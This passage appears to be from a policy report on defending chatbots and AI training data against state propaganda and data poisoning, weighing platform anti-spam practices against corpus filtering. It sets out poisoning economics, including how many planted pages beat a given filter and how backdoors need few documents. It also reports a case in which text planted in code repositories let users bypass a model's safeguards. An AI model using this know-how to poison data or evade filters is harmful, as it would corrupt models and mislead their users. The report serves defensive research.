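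Operators could use software, rather than the model, to add such warnings. The software would check each retrieved page against public databases of state media and the US register of foreign agents, then label the citation. Checking more pages would add little cost. This method would work well for Xinhua, RT and the Hanover Institute, which do not hide their backers, but it would miss a covert site until somebody exposed it.

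Refusing to answer prevents false answers but also good ones. It can also serve a government directly, as when Chinese chatbots decline to discuss topics Beijing considers sensitive. Under a narrower rule, a chatbot would withhold a verdict when every source traces back to one party in a dispute, or when no established outlet has reported a serious accusation. It would still say what it had found and what was missing. This rule might have prevented Mistral's unqualified yes about Volnoye and the answers about Talarico. It would also delay confirmation of true stories that small outlets break first. In countries where the state controls all the major media, the chatbot would have to withhold its verdict on almost everything.

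Search engines already show warnings for some data voids, though inconsistently, and Alyukov's team suggests passing those warnings on to chatbots. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots usually give a better answer when asked to look at the evidence a second time. An operator could make the chatbot do this automatically for questions with few good sources, though it would answer more slowly.

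Filling the void with reliable articles addresses the cause of the problem, since Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when reliable sources are sparse. Wack and others also found that fact-checks may greatly improve models' answers once they enter the training data. A fact-check can help even in another language. Caulfield described a chatbot that found the only rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English. One article can therefore serve every chatbot that searches the web, and it rebuts a claim however many copies exist. This makes volume, the Pravda network's main strength, much less useful. But each new claim needs a new article, and a claim invented in minutes can take days to check.

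Companies can also correct individual answers once someone reports them. After NPR shared its failed queries, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. These corrections are fast, but they may cover only the reported wording, much as TikTok removed the fake engagement that researchers reported but left similar activity elsewhere. Auditors could check for this by withholding some questions about the same claims. If a chatbot then answers the reported questions correctly but still fails the withheld ones, the company has fixed specific answers without fixing the underlying weakness.

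## Which defences scaled, and which carry over to AI data

A defence scales if it stays affordable as attacks grow and keeps working as attackers adapt. By that standard, three of the nine practices below have scaled against spammers, at least under the conditions they depend on, and none has fully scaled against states. These are judgements, because nobody has tested the practices side by side.

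| Practice | Against spammers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk automated filtering | Yes. Checking one more message costs almost nothing, and user reports keep the filter up to date. | Partly. It catches mass copies but not a few well-written articles. |
| Raising account prices | Partly. It works only while an account costs more than it earns, and merchants adapt within weeks. | No. Even expensive accounts are a minor cost for a government. |
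| Cutting off payment | Yes, for card sales. Few banks accept the business, and test purchases reveal which ones do. | No. A government does not depend on sales. |
| Investigator-led takedowns | No. There are too many small sellers to investigate one by one. | Partly. One case can remove thousands of accounts, but the operators return or move. |
| Demotion in ranking | Yes. One change affects every page, and a page that nobody sees earns nothing. | Partly. It shrinks an outlet's audience, but the outlet can move to new domains and platforms. |
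| Domain blocklists | No. A new domain often costs less than a dollar. | Partly. They work on broadcasters that rely on a known name, but not on covert sites. |
| Volunteer review | Partly. Bots and editors undo crude edits quickly, but volunteers have limited time. | No. A patient or coerced insider can take over the review. |
| Identity checks | Partly. They make accounts more expensive, but buyers go where checks are weakest. | No. States can use stolen identities or hire real people. |
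| Sharing threat information | Partly. One company's discovery protects others cheaply, but spammers soon change addresses. | Partly. Tips have exposed several operations, but somebody has to find the first lead. |

Defences need to be judged separately against spammers and states, because a state can afford fake accounts at prices that would deter most spammers. In 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a fake account cost an average of 1.3 euro cents on X, 8.6 on Facebook and 71.5 on VKontakte. VKontakte also removed 96% of the fake accounts in their test. If it removed bought accounts at the same rate, each remaining account would cost almost €18 (0.715 / 0.04). Few spammers could earn that back, but even at that price a government could replace every Facebook account that Spamouflage lost in 2023 for about €138,000.

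The evidence for demotion is stronger than for most of these practices. Graphika's *Faltering on Facebook, Ignored on Instagram* (2024) reports that Russian state media posted much less, and drew much less engagement, after Meta restricted them in early 2022. But Meta (2023) saw the outlets moving to other platforms and using new domains to escape the demotion.

Takedowns also move operations elsewhere. According to Meta's *Q3 2023 Adversarial Threat Report*, after Meta removed a small Russian network, its operators apparently switched to other apps and created another media brand. Meta considered Doppelgänger's persistence normal for a wartime campaign directed by the Russian presidential administration.

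### Deleting the page does not repair the model

A platform can let a doubtful account in and delete it a month later, but deleting a planted page does not repair a model that has already trained on it.

For pretraining data, takedowns therefore mainly protect the next model. The developer needs records to find out whether the current model was trained on an exposed network's sites. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) proposes recording each document's web address and collection time, and logging every filter or change applied to the data.

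Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, goes further and recommends tamper-proof tracking of everything a model trains on. This would also make it harder for an insider to slip in extra data. Its author suspects that leading AI companies rely on testing the finished model.

Ratings and web search are more like a social network in this respect, because a company can remove bad votes or block bad pages later. Blocking still depends on someone keeping a blocklist current and applying it. Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026) shows that legal sanctions on an outlet do not automatically keep it out of chatbots' answers.

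### Text without logins

Platforms rely heavily on account behaviour to detect abuse. In a talk on Facebook's defences, Stein (2011) said the company could use information such as spam reports, hidden posts, rejected friend requests and the structure of the whole network. Facebook's *Deep Entity Classification* describes a later system for finding abusive accounts among potentially billions, using features that attackers would struggle to manipulate.

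Someone building a corpus sees mostly text, web addresses and links. Some signs of coordination remain visible, such as sites that copy one another or share a server, and developers could partly automate the search for them. But this search would not help with comments planted on other people's websites, because the server belongs to an innocent publisher.

Behavioural detection carries over much better to ratings, because raters have accounts. An AI company can also learn from how people use its chatbot. OpenAI connected the research centre in Latin America to Russian users of ChatGPT, so it could exclude the centre's site from training data without deciding which articles were propaganda. Checking the writers' identities would not have exposed the centre, because many were real local employees.

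### Small doses

On a platform, propaganda needs an audience, so removing 99% of it probably prevents most of the harm. If an attacker plants *N* pages in a crawl and a filter catches a share *d* of them, the number that get through is

*N*(1 − *d*)

A backdoor may need only a fixed number of these surviving documents. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough for a simple backdoor and 100 were not. If those figures held for a commercial model, cutting the number of planted documents from 25,000 to 250 would not stop that backdoor, but cutting it further to 100 would.

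Bulk filtering carries over better to belief poisoning than to backdoors. As on a platform, reducing the volume of planted text should reduce its influence, even if some remains.

Demotion also carries over to AI data. A developer can give doubtful sites less weight in training instead of removing them, and a search system can rank them lower. Halving a site's weight would weaken its influence on a disputed topic, but an attacker planting a backdoor could make up for it with twice as many pages.

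### Months between attempts

Zeltser's *The Adversarial Cycle of Computer Attacks and Defenses* explains a model of this contest that Facebook engineers developed. An attack runs freely until the defender detects it and prepares a response, which then blocks the attack until the attacker notices and changes method. This cycle can be very short on a platform. Stein illustrated it with a phishing attack plotted over about 20 hours.

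Someone poisoning a corpus usually has to wait much longer to find out whether the attack worked, because a company must first train and release a model. If a company releases two newly pretrained models a year, the attacker gets two results a year. In the meantime, the attacker can check whether Common Crawl saved a page and practise against any filter whose code is public. A failure is still hard to interpret, because the crawler, the filters or post-training could have caused it.

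This delay gives a developer an advantage that platforms rarely have. Forethought suggests studying what defenders can achieve if they move last. For example, a developer training a model in December 2026 on a crawl from 2024 can filter it using what investigators have exposed since, and the attacker cannot change the archived pages.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend protecting this advantage by keeping filters secret and splitting the work between teams, so that no single insider understands the whole system. They acknowledge that this would slow the work and could make the filters worse.

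The delay also hurts the developer, because people report spam within hours but nobody reports a backdoor whose trigger they have never seen. The advantage that the delay gives the developer doesn't exist in web search, where publishers see their results at once.

### Two million wrongly discarded pages

Platforms have to limit false alarms because a wrongful ban harms a real user. An AI developer usually loses almost nothing by discarding a harmless web page, so its filter can be much less precise, as a calculation with assumed figures shows.

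Suppose a crawl contains 2 billion pages, 25,000 of them planted, and a filter catches 99% of the planted pages but also flags 0.1% of the clean ones.

| | Planted pages | Clean pages |
|---|---|---|
| In the crawl | 25,000 | 1,999,975,000 |
| Flagged | 24,750 | about 2,000,000 |
| Not flagged | 250 | about 1,998,000,000 |

The share of flagged pages that are planted is

24,750 / (24,750 + 2,000,000) ≈ 1.2%

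or about one in 82. A platform that banned 81 genuine users for every fake account would soon have to stop.

Having people check the flagged pages would be impractical. At one minute a page, checking those from a single crawl would take about 34,000 hours, or a month's work for some 225 people. Reviewers would often disagree, as the trained annotators who read pages on pro-Kremlin narratives did. The checks would also only restore clean pages that had been wrongly flagged, since reviewers would never see the 250 planted pages that the filter missed.

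Discarding everything the filter flags is much easier. It removes one clean page in 1,000, far less than developers already throw away. For example, when Graf and colleagues ran pages with comments through Dolma 3's ordinary filters, the filters rejected more than nine in ten.

Banerjee and Aarne object that realistic filters would remove a lot of harmless data and make models less capable. That depends on a filter's error rate and on which pages it wrongly removes. Losing 0.1% of pages at random should hardly matter. But a filter for political propaganda makes most of its mistakes on honest pages about politics, the ones that counteract planted claims.

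The 250 planted pages that remain are a more serious problem, because they could be enough for a simple backdoor if the rest of the pipeline kept them all. A better filter helps, but the attacker can respond by publishing more pages.

| Pages planted | Get through if the filter catches 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 250 | 25 | 2–3 |
| 250,000 | 2,500 | 250 | 25 |
| 2,500,000 | 25,000 | 2,500 | 250 |

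At a tenth of a cent per page, the 250,000 pages needed to beat a 99.9% filter would cost $250, or more if other filters removed some of the remaining pages.

Banerjee and Aarne make a similar calculation in tokens. They assume a future model trained on 100 trillion tokens and a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. An attacker would then need to plant 287 million tokens, or 0.00029% of the corpus. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters would let enough poisoned text through. Their calculation keeps the filter's accuracy fixed as the attack grows, but a larger campaign gives the developer more examples to learn from and more repetition to notice, unless the attacker varies the pages.

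### Pages that share a blind spot

The calculation also assumes that the filter misses each planted page independently. If it had a 1% chance of missing each of the 25,000 pages, between about 200 and 300 would almost always get through. But pages from one operation tend to resemble one another, so a filter that misses one is likely to miss others like it.

If a tenth of the planted pages share a style that the filter catches only half the time, 1,250 of those 2,500 pages get through, along with 225 of the rest. That makes 1,475, nearly six times as many as before, although the filter still catches 94% of the planted pages. If every page has a trait that the filter misses, all 25,000 get through, so the attacker could have published just 250. Banerjee and Aarne cite a technique whose poisoned data evaded filters even when the defenders knew exactly what the attack was meant to do.

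Resemblance between pages can also help the developer. One exposed page might lead to thousands of others built from the same template, as with the fake Twitter accounts that each merchant's software produced.

A second filter is therefore most useful when it examines something different from the first. If two filters each missed 1% of planted pages and their errors were unrelated, together they would miss 0.01%, or two or three pages out of 25,000. Two language models reading the same text would probably make many of the same mistakes. Checking server records, or comparing the page with an older copy, should add more than a second language model would.

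### The operations nobody found

A serious objection to drawing any of these lessons from platforms is that nobody has measured their success against the operations they failed to detect. Bateman and Jackson (2024), in *Countering Disinformation Effectively*, found virtually no published research on whether takedowns reduce the amount or effect of disinformation. A database they cite lists 326 actions against influence operations that four companies disclosed between September 2017 and August 2021. Disclosures grew after 2016, but that could reflect more operations, better detection or greater willingness to publish.

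The companies' views on how well their defences worked conflict. Facebook said in 2021 that it had made influence operations less effective, but Bateman and Jackson found no other major platform making such a broad claim. A leaked draft of a review that Twitter commissioned that year indicates that employees thought attackers adapted so quickly that removals neither discouraged them nor raised their costs. If the employees were right, AI developers who copy these methods may catch only the clumsiest attackers.

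Outside searches confirm that platforms miss many accounts that break their rules. Democracy Reporting International monitored five elections in 2024 and 2025 and found 735 TikTok accounts that impersonated parties or candidates. TikTok removed about 580 of them (78.9%) only after the group reported them, so it evidently agreed that those accounts broke its rules. The group's search may have missed others.

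Researchers who studied spam and fake-account markets tested defences on messages and accounts they already knew about, so they could count how many the defences missed. In the Riga tests, removals rose from 13% in 2024 to 50.4% in 2025. Adding Bluesky accounts for little of that rise, since the 2025 average without it is still 49.7%.

These tests show that automated defences against commercial spam and fake accounts can work and can improve, which answers the objection for those threats. The objection still stands for careful state operations, because no researcher has bought one to test the defences. The case for copying bulk filtering is therefore stronger than the case for copying takedowns.

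Bateman and Jackson report some independent evidence on takedowns. US intelligence analysts thought the Internet Research Agency had tried new tactics in 2020 probably because companies and law enforcement were shutting down its fake personas. They considered these tactics short-lived and perhaps ineffective. But US agencies also tracked a wider range of foreign actors trying to influence the 2020 election than in earlier elections.

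AI developers can measure how well their own filters work better than outsiders can measure a platform's. Banerjee and Aarne recommend adding known malicious samples to the data and checking whether the filters catch them. A developer can do this in a private copy of the crawl, without putting anything on the live web. The samples should include careful writing by people who have not seen the filter, since a test using only crude spam would repeat the platforms' problem.

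### Proposals to share what developers find

Published proposals for protecting training data borrow more from cybersecurity than from platforms' work on influence operations. The Atlantic Council's *Securing AI Data Supply Chain* (2025) treats training data as one of seven components of a supply chain and considers who might attack each one. Government guidance summarised by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025) recommends validating data at collection and using hashes to detect later changes. Hashes would reveal tampering with a stored corpus, but not a page planted before the crawl.

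Sharing threat information may be the platform practice best suited to pretraining. Many developers start from the same public crawl, so one company's discovery of a planted network could help all of them. The slow pace of training also keeps the information useful for longer. A spammer can abandon a listed domain within an hour, but the pages Common Crawl has already saved from it stay in the archive, and every developer can still filter them out of its training data.

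Banerjee and Aarne propose a US centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security agencies would exchange such warnings. As an example of an incident it might handle, they report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users get around the model's safeguards. A quick warning could have helped other developers remove the same text before their next training run.

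Platforms already have regular exchanges of this kind. GIFCT, an industry group that works against terrorist use of the internet, reports that investigators from its member companies met every month in 2025 (GIFCT, 2025). AI companies have an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, but Banerjee and Aarne point out that governments take no part in it. They also warn that competition law may not protect companies that exchange details of poisoning attacks, and they want the US government to guarantee this protection.

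The US government was still developing an AI threat-sharing centre in February 2026, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). That July it introduced a separate Treasury-run clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. CyberScoop says Gold Eagle collects reports of software vulnerabilities and decides which to patch first. To help with poisoned training data, it would also have to circulate suspect domains and copies of planted text, and developers would have to search the corpora they had already trained on.
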